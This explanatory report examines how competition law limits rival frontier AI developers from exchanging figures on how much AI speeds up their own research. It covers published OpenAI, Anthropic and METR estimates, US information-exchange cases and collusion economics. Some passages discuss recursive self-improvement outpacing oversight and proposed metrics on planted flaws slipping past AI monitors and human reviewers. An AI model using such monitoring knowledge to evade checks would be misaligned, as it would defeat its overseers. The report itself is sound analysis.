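# Antitrust limits on rival AI developers sharing figures on how much AI speeds up their research

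## What are research speedup figures, and why might rivals share them?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, now use those models to do part of their own research. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, write research code, run experiments and monitor the training of later models. A research speedup figure is any measure of how much this accelerates or automates a developer's AI research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published some of these figures. Outsiders want more, and want to be able to compare them between companies. The simplest way to make this possible would be for developers to share figures and agree on what to count, but competition law (called antitrust law in the US) limits what rivals may tell one another about their business.

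### The published figures

The fullest set of figures so far is in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), released on November 18. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents managed 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users as much as $23,000.

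Some of these figures measure research inputs and others measure outputs, and the inputs have grown very fast. An OpenAI post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports that in mid-August the company's median researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day, and that its research organization got 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. By November the ratio had risen to 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such figures by the safety organization Apollo Research.

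The success rates need more careful interpretation. OpenAI explained in its September post that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed, and that the company excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It also disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so many tasks counted as completed were not completed unaided. The rates also cover only work that researchers chose to delegate. If researchers start delegating harder problems, the success rate could fall even as agents take on more of the research.

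Anthropic has published other measures. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* put the code that its engineers ship each quarter at eight times the 2021–2025 average. In September the company said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. "Leads" means that the agent completes most of a task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. It is one level on a six-step scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The share rises above 90% when it includes the level below, "AI collaborates", where agents do large chunks of the work under close direction.

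The one substantial outside estimate comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, and drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other companies. AP (2026) left out much of this detail, reporting simply that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

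### Why outsiders want them, and why one company's number is not enough

Speedup figures attract interest mainly because of recursive self-improvement, Anthropic's and OpenAI's term for AI that designs and develops its own successor. OpenAI says it has already built an "automated research intern" and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If each model speeds up the development of the next, models could improve faster than governments or the developers' own safety staff can respond, and a speedup figure is the closest thing to an early measure of this. Developers also attach consequences to such measures. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by mid-July, while agreeing that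 the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Two commentators who looked at the evidence in November 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about how soon full self-improvement might arrive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws on METR's assessment of Anthropic and concludes that a naive extrapolation puts it perhaps less than a year away. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares a projection from public benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The projection implied that by September the best models could finish 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times the length OpenAI observed in its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the length Google observed (about 9 minutes).

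Part of the gap comes from the difference between tidy benchmark problems and real work. The gap may also exist because Anthropic is far ahead of the other two, an objection that Naam takes up. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic has not published task data in the same detail. Nobody can tell from one developer's figure whether the whole field is accelerating or only that company.

The figures also can't be averaged as they stand, because they measure different things. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks of a certain length, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all its research and development work. The eightfold rise in code is even harder to interpret. Suppose research requires coding and other work in fixed proportion, and researchers used to spend a share *s* of their time on the other work. If coding became instant, they could spend all their time on the other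 work and would get through 1/*s* times as much research as before. If they had split their time evenly, their research would double, and the amount of useful code could only double too. An eightfold rise therefore means either that coding once took up nearly all of their time or, more plausibly, that engineers now write more code for each unit of research because code takes less effort to write. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, analyzed Anthropic's number with a bottleneck model of this sort, though some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions.

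Other kinds of evidence also have faults. Benchmarks of AI research skill mostly lack a human baseline, and their problems can be far simpler than work at the frontier, as METR (2026) noted in July. Staff surveys are easy to run, and Anthropic relied on one in its February risk report. But METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people struggle to estimate their own speedup.

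Researchers and at least one developer have therefore proposed common measures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026) lists metrics that include tests of research ability, randomized comparisons of people working with and without AI, staff surveys, researcher headcount, the division of computing power among uses, and records of what AI systems have permission to do. It recommends that companies track some of these and that third parties track others, such as headcount, from public sources. Pistillo and colleagues think many of the popular metrics are already close to useless, since a share of AI-written code above 90% has little room left to rise. They want a US government center to set a standard built around review and decision-making. It would cover how many deliberately planted flaws get past both AI monitors and human reviewers, how long people take to deal with a flagged problem,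 how much computing power agents may spend at their own discretion, and which decisions the company reserves for people. OpenAI has called for shared standards and said the law should require developers to track their progress publicly. Its September post took a modest first step toward common measures by using a classification of research tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

### Why a developer might keep its figures back, and want its rivals'

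In the same post, OpenAI said that it would balance openness against the need to protect proprietary information. Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the profit a firm forgoes because rivals or others act on what it discloses. Disclosing a speedup figure could have such a cost. A competitor that still pays people to watch its training runs learns from the 79% that agents can probably take over much of that job, and from the 25% that it should wait before trusting them with model-serving code, without paying for the trials. It can also compare its own spending with the $2,400 a day. A sudden jump in the numbers might reveal that a much stronger model is coming, in time for the rival to bring forward a release or cut a price. Others may also act on the figures, since a high one may invite new regulation and a low one may disappoint investors.

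The best real evidence that sharing can help rivals comes from METR's work at Anthropic. The company let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to hold back confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers." That is the company's own account, and redactions can also spare a company embarrassment. But Anthropic apparently saw less risk in releasing the headline multiple than in releasing the data behind it. OpenAI publishes success rates by task, which suggests that releasing some detail may do less harm than a cautious company fears, or that the goodwill, recruits and investors it attracts outweigh the harm.

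A company may also publish less than it knows. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. The two statements are compatible, but someone who read only the public one would have been much more confident than Anthropic was that the speedup was below two.

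A developer has its own reasons to want its rivals' figures. If its agents fail at three-quarters of some type of task, it cannot tell from its own data whether current models are bad at that work or its own tools are. A rival's figure would answer the question. The developer would also like to know whether it is ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI both talk about AI that builds its successors, and a company that expects an early lead to compound will spend differently depending on how close the next company is. Safety is another motive. Several AI leaders have called for slower development, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist did so in September. A company may be more willing to hold back if it can see that its rivals are not racing ahead.

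Each developer would thus gain from seeing the others' figures but may lose by showing its own. The natural solution is a swap, in which each developer shares its figures only if the others do too, but this requires an understanding between competitors.

### The basic idea of competition law

Competition law starts from the principle that each firm should decide for itself how to compete. Its central prohibition is on agreements between competitors that restrict competition, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output. In the United States this prohibition is in Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, in the European Union in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, and in the United Kingdom in the Competition Act 1998. A court can infer an agreement from how the parties behave, even if they signed nothing. Sharing information matters because companies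 that know each other's plans may be able to coordinate without making a promise. An information exchange occurs when competitors pass business information to one another, directly or through a third party. The information is competitively sensitive if it is non-public and would reduce a rival's uncertainty about how a firm will compete. An unpublished speedup figure could well be competitively sensitive, since it bears on how soon a developer will have a better model to sell.

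In the United States, the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce antitrust law. In Europe, the European Commission, national authorities and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority do so. Private parties, such as customers who overpaid because suppliers colluded, can also sue, and in the United States successful plaintiffs recover three times their damages plus legal fees. Customers could therefore sue AI developers over an exchange of safety-related data even if the current government had no objection to it.

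### Four routes for a speedup figure

A developer can publish its figures alone, as OpenAI did in November. This informs the public directly, and the legal risk is low because publishing alone requires no agreement with anyone. But the developer bears all the competitive harm from revealing proprietary information, and it chooses the metric, date and wording.

A developer can exchange figures with its rivals. Each participant gets something in return for what it reveals, and their engineers could compare definitions in as much detail as they liked. Outsiders learn nothing unless the companies also publish. This arrangement also raises the most concern under competition law.

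In a pooled report, several developers send their confidential figures to a third party, which publishes a statistic, such as the average or the median, without naming anyone. The public would learn about the field as a whole without any company having to disclose its own figure. This works only if the contributors measure the same thing, which they currently do not, and if nobody can work out a company's figure from the published statistic. With only two contributors, either could double the average and subtract its own figure to get the other's.

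Finally, a developer can report to a government or an outside evaluator. Pistillo and colleagues favor confidential disclosure to public authorities, with independent checks on accuracy. METR's stay at Anthropic is an example of disclosure to a private evaluator. The recipient does not compete with the developer, so it can see far more than a rival should. The terms of access determine how much everyone else learns, and Anthropic's terms let it remove any non-public information from what METR published.

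## When does US law forbid competitors to exchange information?

US law has no general ban on competitors exchanging information. Whether an exchange is legal depends mostly on what the firms share, how many firms there are and what they could do with the information. Courts have decided this case by case for more than a century, in disputes over lumber, cardboard boxes, salaries and turkeys. None of the leading cases concerns research progress, so applying them to speedup figures involves some guesswork.

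### Two ways an exchange can break the law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of ...". Taken literally, this would outlaw most business deals, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that separate firms acted together and that their arrangement restrains competition unreasonably. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026) explains that a few kinds of agreement between competitors are per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn them without proof of actual harm. These include agreements to fix prices, restrict output, rig bids or divide up markets. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it.

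An exchange of information can be evidence of a hidden agreement. In July 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described how plaintiffs can prove such an agreement, in a ruling on an alleged conspiracy among turkey processors (*In re Turkey Antitrust Litigation*). Economic evidence, such as several firms cutting production at about the same time, suggests that the firms were not competing. Other evidence, such as emails between rivals about their plans, suggests that they had agreed not to compete. The stronger the economic evidence, the less of the other kind a plaintiff needs. An agreement to limit output is illegal even if it had no effect on the market price.

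An exchange of information can also be unlawful even if the firms never agreed on a price or an output level. Courts judge such exchanges under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the exchange substantially harms competition. Direct evidence would be a rise in prices or a fall in quality. Indirect evidence would be proof of the firms' market power, plus some reason to think that the exchange harms competition. The defendants can then point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved them.

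It may be fairly easy to prove that firms agreed to exchange information. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a brief that the Justice Department filed in February in a case about frozen potatoes. The department argued that competitors may be acting together when each shares information expecting the others to do the same, whether or not a third party runs the exchange. That argument would cover developers who send their speedup figures to a neutral body on condition that their rivals do too. Using a neutral body can make the exchange less harmful, but on this view it does not remove the agreement.

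### The leading cases

The Supreme Court first condemned an information exchange in *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921). About 365 hardwood producers, who accounted for roughly a third of US output, had joined an "Open Competition Plan". Each sent a trade association copies of its invoices, daily shipping reports and monthly figures for production and stock, which the association could audit. The association sent back weekly lists of individual sales, with the price and the buyer's name. Members also estimated their future production and met regularly, and at these meetings the association's statistician warned them against producing too much. Prices rose steeply in 1919. The majority concluded that the plan was a scheme to restrict output and raise prices. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that small, scattered mills were only replacing rumor with facts, and that firms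 might merge if the law barred them from cooperating in this way.

Four years later, in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925), the Court allowed an exchange in a far more concentrated industry. Twenty-two firms made about 70% of the relevant flooring. Their association circulated average costs, a booklet of freight rates, and statistics on past sales and stocks. By the time of the lawsuit, the statistics no longer showed which member had made which sale. They covered only completed transactions and also appeared in trade journals that most of the buyers read. The members met, but the government did not prove that they discussed future prices at their meetings. The number of firms seems to have mattered less in these two cases than what the reports contained and what members did at their meetings.

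In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes asked each other directly for the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer, with no association or report involved. Together they accounted for about 90% of shipments from plants in the Southeast. They exchanged prices irregularly, and each answered because it expected the same in return. Boxes made to the same specification were interchangeable, and lower prices did not make customers buy many more of them, so a price cut mostly moved sales from one supplier to another. A supplier that learned its rival's price would usually match it. The Court found a violation because the exchange had kept prices closer together than they would otherwise have been, even though new firms were entering the market and prices were drifting down.

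*Container* left some doubt about whether exchanging prices was per se illegal. The Court answered this in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), a criminal case against plasterboard makers that had phoned each other to check what they were offering specific customers. The companies said they needed the calls to comply with a price discrimination law, which let a seller match a rival's lower price. The Court did not accept this as a general excuse, but it held that exchanges of information are not per se illegal, because some exchanges make markets more competitive. It also held that a criminal conviction requires proof of intent. It named the structure of the industry and the nature of the information as the most important factors in judging an exchange, and current prices as the most dangerous information to share.

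The case closest to a modern benchmarking service is *Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001). Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies, which together employed 80–90% of the industry's managerial, professional and technical staff, had used salary surveys to hold down wages. Although a consulting firm collected and averaged the data, the federal appeals court in New York let the case go ahead. According to Todd, the companies could get regularly updated averages for groups of as few as three competitors and use them to work out each other's salary budgets. They also met to discuss the results, and their employees never saw the data. The court decided only whether these allegations, if true, would amount to a violation, not whether the companies had broken the law.

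Several factors recur in these cases, and no single one is decisive. A concentrated market raises the risk because fewer rivals are easier to follow and coordinate with. Recent data reveals more about what a rival is doing now, and detailed data shows where to respond. Publication lowers the risk because customers or employees can use the same information when they bargain. Removing names also helps, but only if readers cannot work out whose figures they are looking at. Meetings about the results are risky because firms can use them to tell each other how they plan to react. The federal agencies have withdrawn the safety zones that set numerical limits for some of these factors.

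### Agri Stats and RealPage

Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, ran benchmarking services for meat processors. The Justice Department sued it in September 2023, and six states later joined. Processors that used Agri Stats accounted for more than 90% of US sales of broiler chicken, 80% of pork and 90% of turkey, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Condemns DOJ for Dropping Agri Stats Meatpacking Cartel Case*. The Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) contains the complaint, the proposed settlement and the government's explanation of the settlement.

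The government alleged that Agri Stats took data straight from processors' accounting systems, audited it, converted it to common measures and returned it in reports hundreds of pages long. Weekly reports contained data 6 to 13 days old and usually named and ranked the participating plants. The sales reports showed each processor how its price for a product, such as a certain cut of boneless chicken breast, compared with the national average, and how much more it could earn by charging that average. Processors had to contribute complete data to receive anything, and Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to restaurants, grocers, farmers or workers.

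Production data could have a similar effect. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms, a chicken producer, told investors that it made no sense to expand because, judging by the Agri Stats reports, nobody else was going to. This is an unusually clear example of a firm using exchanged information to decide that it didn't need to compete harder.

The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, found that chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price when Agri Stats marked it low as to cut a price when Agri Stats marked it high. In a competitive market, the two should be about equally likely. Rysman also estimated that after Agri Stats stopped its pork and turkey reports in 2019, pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6%, allowing for other causes. No trial tested these findings.

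In February 2026, the judge denied Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in the Justice Department's information-sharing suit because many factual issues remained (MLex, *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied*, 2026). The two sides settled in May, shortly before the trial.

The settlement bans the sales reports entirely. Agri Stats may still report most other information, but only as averages for the whole industry or for each quartile, without naming or ranking participants. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if it reflects a production decision. If a report covers at least half of US sales, each average must combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70% of it. A subsidiary may continue to publish broader price reports, but any new product category needs at least five processors,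 none with more than half of sales. Agri Stats must offer nearly all its reports for sale to anyone in the United States, and pay for a monitor. It has had to follow these terms since May 18, when the court entered an interim order pending final approval.

These limits bind only Agri Stats, so another industry cannot treat them as a safe harbor. But they show what the Justice Department was willing to accept from a company it had accused of decades of harm. Some critics thought it accepted too little. Hepner, quoted in Agri-Pulse's *Proposed settlement would limit Agri Stats reporting*, objected that processors could get around the limits by sharing more data publicly. The objection has some merit because rivals can see public figures, but customers can at least use them too.

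RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department claimed that competing landlords were supplying current, non-public data on rents, occupancy and leases to train its pricing model, according to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*. A landlord could benefit from a rival's figures without seeing them, because the software could use them in its recommendations. Under a settlement the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models on non-public data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and may not use rivals' non-public data when it calculates a rent. The gap between 12 months and 45 days suggests that there is no standard age at which data becomes safe.

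### The turkey litigation

Buyers of turkey had also sued processors and Agri Stats, alleging both a hidden agreement to cut production and an unlawful exchange of information through the reports. In March 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief that lets the government comment on a case to which it is not a party. The department took no position on who should win, but disputed several of the defendants' legal arguments. It argued that courts should not presume that information exchanges are lawful, that plaintiffs do not need a statistical comparison of prices before and after an exchange, and that an exchange of averages can break the law even if nobody can link the data to a particular firm. For the last point it relied partly on a 2025 ruling in similar litigation over pork, in which the court held that the effect on competition matters more than the format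 of the data.

Judge Sunil Harjani ruled in July on motions by five processors and rejected the claim against all five that the exchange was unlawful in itself (A&O Shearman, *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment And Sends Turkey Price-Fixing Claims To Trial*, 2026). He found no evidence that the processors had used the reports to police production cuts or find opportunities to raise prices, as the buyers claimed. He also thought that aggregated data from a third party looked more like the exchanges that courts had allowed.

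Three of the five, Butterball, Jennie-O and Prestage, still had to face a jury on the hidden-agreement claim. Harjani pointed to conference committee meetings where competitors exchanged information, their work on an industry outlook report, and direct communications about production cuts. Internal documents contained phrases like "do our part" and "industry discipline". He dismissed the claims against the other two, Foster and Perdue, because they had not communicated directly enough with rivals to support an inference that they joined an agreement. He called the evidence against the remaining three "far from overwhelming", according to Law360's *Butterball, 2 More Head For Ill. Turkey Price Fix Trials*.

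The processors remained in court because they had talked to each other, not because of the anonymized reports. That is encouraging for a pooled report of speedup figures, provided the contributors do not also meet to discuss their plans. But this is only one trial judge's reading of the evidence. The government's expert had reached a very different conclusion about the effect of the same company's turkey reports, and the judge in the government's case thought the question needed a trial.

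The litigation was expensive despite the win on one claim. The direct buyers settled with the remaining defendants, and Harjani canceled their October trial, as Law360 reported in *Ill. Judge OKs Direct Buyers' Last Turkey Deals, Striking Trial*. On November 24 the court gave final approval to settlements worth about $90 million with six producers and Agri Stats, according to PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026). The approval did not establish that anyone had violated the law. By comparison, Agri Stats agreed to pay $350,000 to the states in the government's case, according to a settlement document from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

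### Is a speedup figure competitively sensitive?

The cases are about prices, output and wages, and a speedup figure is none of these. Nobody could calculate the price of a model from the share of research tasks that agents complete. But the Justice Department took a broader view when it explained the Agri Stats settlement. It warned about "market observability", meaning how well firms can see each other's strategic choices, and included information that reveals those choices only indirectly, such as costs, which help a rival predict prices.

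Some speedup figures reveal costs fairly directly, such as how much AI the median researcher uses each day. Others give some indication of future products, as breeder chick numbers do in the chicken industry. Companies place these chicks long before the resulting meat reaches shops, so a rival who knows the number of chicks can predict supply. The Agri Stats settlement requires the longer, 90-day delay for this sort of production decision. A sudden rise in research automation could similarly be a sign of a better model to come, but it would be a much worse predictor, since nobody knows exactly how faster research translates into better models.

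Sharing efficient practices can help weaker firms improve, but the Federal Register notice also raises the concern that firms may invest less in innovation if their competitors can quickly copy the results. This concern applies more to the methods behind a speedup figure than to the figure itself, because a rival that learns the figure still has to find out how to match it.

The settlement also lets Agri Stats keep some technical measures for contributors only, including growth rates, electricity use and the temperature of scalding tanks. The Justice Department said the evidence did not indicate that these could harm competition. Developers could argue that their figures are also harmless, since agent success rates are technical measures of how well a process works. But AI developers compete largely by producing a better model sooner, so research productivity is much closer to the main way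 they compete than tank temperature is for meat processors.

A recent, unpublished figure for a single developer would thus probably count as competitively sensitive, but a plaintiff would find harm harder to prove than in a case about prices. AI models are also less interchangeable than cardboard boxes, so a developer cannot respond to a rival's research progress as simply as a box maker can match a price quote. And the plaintiff would have to define the market. If it includes freely available models from many companies, the few developers exchanging figures may have little power over it.

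Some features that would make speedup figures more useful to outsiders would also make a private exchange riskier. The Justice Department lists reliability as a risk factor because firms can coordinate more easily when they trust each other's numbers. Agri Stats audited its data and converted it to common measures, which is roughly what researchers want someone to do for speedup figures. Better measurement is therefore safest when the public gets the results too. Developers can also agree on how to define a task or a success without showing each other any results.

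### Three examples, from least to most risky

Suppose a handful of frontier developers consider exchanging one of three kinds of information. The small number of participants raises the risk in every case, but the other factors differ.

| | Two-year-old industry average | Last quarter's automation rate for each named developer | Planned date and compute budget for an automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
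| Period covered | Distant past | Recent past | Future |
| Detail | One number for the industry | One number per developer | A date and a budget per developer |
| Can rivals identify the developer? | No, with enough contributors | Yes | Yes |
| Closest comparison | The statistics in *Maple Flooring* | Agri Stats' rankings of companies by profit margin | The salary budgets in *Todd* |
| Risk in a private exchange | Low | Fairly high | Highest |

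A rival would learn almost nothing about current plans from a two-year-old average of developers' speedup figures, because AI agents are improving so quickly that nobody would still be using the ones it described. The main danger would be that developers discussed what they intend to do next when they met to prepare the average. But an average that old would be nearly useless as an early warning of recursive self-improvement.

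The quarterly rates are harder to judge. They describe past performance and do not commit a developer to anything, and OpenAI already publishes similar figures. Releasing third-quarter rates in November would satisfy the general 45-day delay in the Agri Stats settlement, but naming each developer would violate its ban on company-level data. A developer that saw its closest rival stay at 30% for several quarters might decide to release its next model later or spend less on it. Regular figures would also help developers check whether the others were keeping to an understanding to slow down. Releasing the rates to everyone at once would lower the risk, but customers would gain less bargaining power than they would from price data, since few of them negotiate over a developer's research methods.

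Plans for an automated researcher are the riskiest to share because they reveal what a developer intends to do while its rivals can still change their own plans. A company would have less reason to hurry if it learned that its main competitor was two years from building one and had a modest compute budget, just as Sanderson Farms saw no reason to expand production. If two developers swapped such plans and then both delayed their projects, a plaintiff could also use the exchange as evidence that they had agreed to the delay, though whether an agreement to slow down research is itself illegal is a separate question.

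How a rival learns of the plan also matters. OpenAI announced its target date publicly, and an announcement a company makes on its own is not an agreement. A private message to Anthropic about the target could still be sensitive if it revealed how firm the date was or how much computing power OpenAI had reserved. The amount of computing power is probably more sensitive, since a rival could infer from it both a cost and how seriously OpenAI takes its target.

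### Competition for staff

Speedup figures may also affect competition between developers as employers. Antitrust law covers competition for workers too, as *Todd* shows, and the complaint against Agri Stats included its reports on workers' pay. According to Arnold & Porter, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission warned 42 law firms in January 2026 that competitors who share sensitive information about pay and benefits can violate the antitrust laws.

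Automation rates can indicate how many people a company will need and for what work, even though they are not salary data. If each developer learns privately that its rivals' agents can handle most of the monitoring of training runs, it can expect those rivals to hire fewer people for that work and may offer candidates less. Planned staff cuts or hiring targets would be more sensitive, because they are closer to the future salary budgets in *Todd*. The labor market could also be more concentrated than the market for AI models, because a customer may be able to switch to a freely available model, while someone whose main skill is training the largest models has only a few possible employers. Publishing the figures would help, because researchers could see which of their skills were still scarce and use this when negotiating their pay.

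## How does shared information harm or help competition?

Courts treat recent and detailed figures as risky because rivals can use them to coordinate. Economists have worked out how this happens, mostly by studying prices and sales. Firms that want to compete less have to monitor one another, and shared data lets them do it. But the same data can make an industry more productive by helping firms avoid dead ends or find good investments.

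### Why colluding firms need information

An agreement to compete less gives each member a reason to break it. If every firm in a market agrees to keep prices high, a firm that secretly offers discounts will win customers from the others and earn more than it would by complying. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that policing such an agreement is a problem of information. Firms that are slow to detect cheating must either set a price only slightly above the competitive level, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to the parts of the market they can watch.

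Suppose rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one secret discount. If a firm gives discounts to *n* customers, the chance that its rivals hear of at least one is 1 − 0.99^*n*, which is 63% for 100 customers and almost 100% for 1,000. Stigler concluded that collusion works better against many small customers than against a few large ones. It also works well against governments that open sealed bids in public to keep purchasing honest, since suppliers can then check exactly what their rivals offered.

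*Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for competition authorities from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, builds on this work. It explains that colluding firms must reach a common understanding, monitor compliance with it, and punish those who deviate. Speedup figures could help with all three. Developers could use a standard measure to state the pace they have in mind, and regular figures would show who has exceeded it, so the others could punish that developer sooner.

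The OECD also lists market conditions that make an information exchange riskier for competition, and frontier AI meets some of them. There are few frontier developers, entry is expensive, and outsiders can see little of a developer's research, so a new figure adds a lot to what rivals know. But the products differ and the technology changes quickly, which makes it harder for rivals to agree on terms for colluding and to tell cheating on those terms from ordinary progress.

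### A worked example of a pacing agreement

In a pacing agreement, developers agree to limit how fast they improve their models. They might do this for safety or for profit. In both cases, each developer gives up a possible advantage on the understanding that the others will too, so each needs a way to monitor whether the others comply.

Suppose a developer earns 10 a quarter while everyone complies with the agreement. If it secretly speeds up, it earns 15, because it has a better model to sell than its rivals expected. When the others find out, the agreement collapses and they all race again, each earning 6 because research costs rise and nobody gains a lasting lead. These numbers are invented, but their order matters. A developer earns the most while its cheating is undetected, less when everyone complies, and the least when everyone races.

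Let *δ* be the value today of one unit of profit earned next quarter, and let *L* be the number of quarters before the others discover the cheating. A developer that always complies has a stream of profits worth 10/(1 − *δ*) today. One that cheats gets 15 for *L* quarters and 6 from then on, which is worth

15 × (1 − *δ*^*L*)/(1 − *δ*) + 6 × *δ*^*L*/(1 − *δ*).

Complying is at least as profitable if

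*δ*^*L* ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) ≈ 0.56.

The top of the fraction is the quarterly gain from cheating undetected, and the bottom is the quarterly loss when the agreement collapses and the cheater has to race. With *δ* = 0.9, complying is worth 100 in total. The value of cheating depends on the lag:

| Quarters before discovery | *δ*^*L* | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
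| 1 | 0.90 | 69 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.73 | 84 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.59 | 97 | Yes, just |
| 6 | 0.53 | 102 | No |

An annual report might come out three months after the end of the year. If a developer started cheating on the agreement in January, its rivals would find out five quarters later, just soon enough to deter cheating. If the report took six months to prepare, they would find out too late and the agreement would fail. Data that is 12 months old, the age used in the RealPage settlement, would therefore be recent enough to sustain this agreement. If a research race unfolds over years, a delay that makes rent data fairly harmless might be too short for research data.

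The example assumes constant profits, an agreement with no end date, honest reporting by the developers, and a permanent collapse. It also assumes that discovery is certain after *L* quarters and impossible before. A discount factor of 0.9 a quarter is low, since it makes profit a year away worth only 66% of profit today. It could suit a developer that expects the market to change completely within a few years. With a more typical factor of 0.97, the agreement would hold even with a lag of 19 quarters.

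The most doubtful assumption for AI is that a cheater keeps no advantage after the collapse. If automated research compounds, a developer that has secretly raced for a year may still be ahead when the others start racing again. If it then earns 8 a quarter instead of 6, the threshold rises to 5/7, or 0.71, and the longest workable lag falls from five quarters to three. If its lead lets it earn 10 or more a quarter, cheating is profitable however quickly the others discover it, so faster reporting would not deter it.

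A speedup figure would also be an incomplete way to detect cheating on a pacing agreement. A developer could hire more researchers or buy more computing power without changing the share of tasks its agents complete. Its figure could also jump because it adopted better software, without breaking any promise. Developers serious about such an agreement would probably want to see one another's computing budgets too.

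### What changes when rivals see only an average

The agreement can still work if the developers see only an average. In the example, they all go back to racing after someone cheats, so they need to notice that somebody cheated but don't need to know who it was.

That would be hard with current speedup figures. If five developers contribute and one raises its task completion rate from 30% to 50%, the average rises by only four points. OpenAI's rate on tasks of two to four hours rose by about ten points a quarter between March and October, so a four-point rise could easily pass for normal progress. Developers in a pacing agreement would expect slower growth than OpenAI's, but they might not know how much slower.

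If the signal is unreliable, the developers may also punish one another when nobody has cheated. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models this problem for firms that limit their output to keep prices up. The firms cannot see one another's output, and the market price depends partly on random changes in demand. They agree on a trigger price, and if the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period before restricting output again. In this model nobody cheats, and every firm knows that a low price only means weak demand. They still have to compete for that period, because otherwise cheating would become profitable.

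The pacing example can also include false alarms. Suppose the average comes out every quarter with no delay. If somebody cheats, the others notice with probability *d* each quarter. If nobody cheats, they wrongly conclude with probability *f* each quarter that somebody has. Either conclusion ends the agreement for good. Relative to permanent racing, complying is worth 4/(1 − *δ*(1 − *f*)) and cheating is worth 9/(1 − *δ*(1 − *d*)). With *δ* = 0.9 and no false alarms, the agreement holds as long as *d* is at least 14%. If false alarms occur in 5% of quarters, *d* must be at least 25%, and the total value of complying drops from 100 to about 88. An average can therefore sustain the agreement even if it fails to reveal cheating in most quarters, but false alarms make the agreement more fragile and less valuable.

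Some averages and totals may help firms collude. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, studied firms that can see only their own sales. These sales vary so much that a firm cannot tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price, which makes collusion difficult. If a third party publishes accurate total sales for the industry, however, the firms can, under some conditions, earn nearly as much as a monopoly would. Total sales usually vary less than one firm's sales, so a secret price cut is likely to show up as a rise in the total, and the firms can detect cheating even if they cannot tell who cheated.

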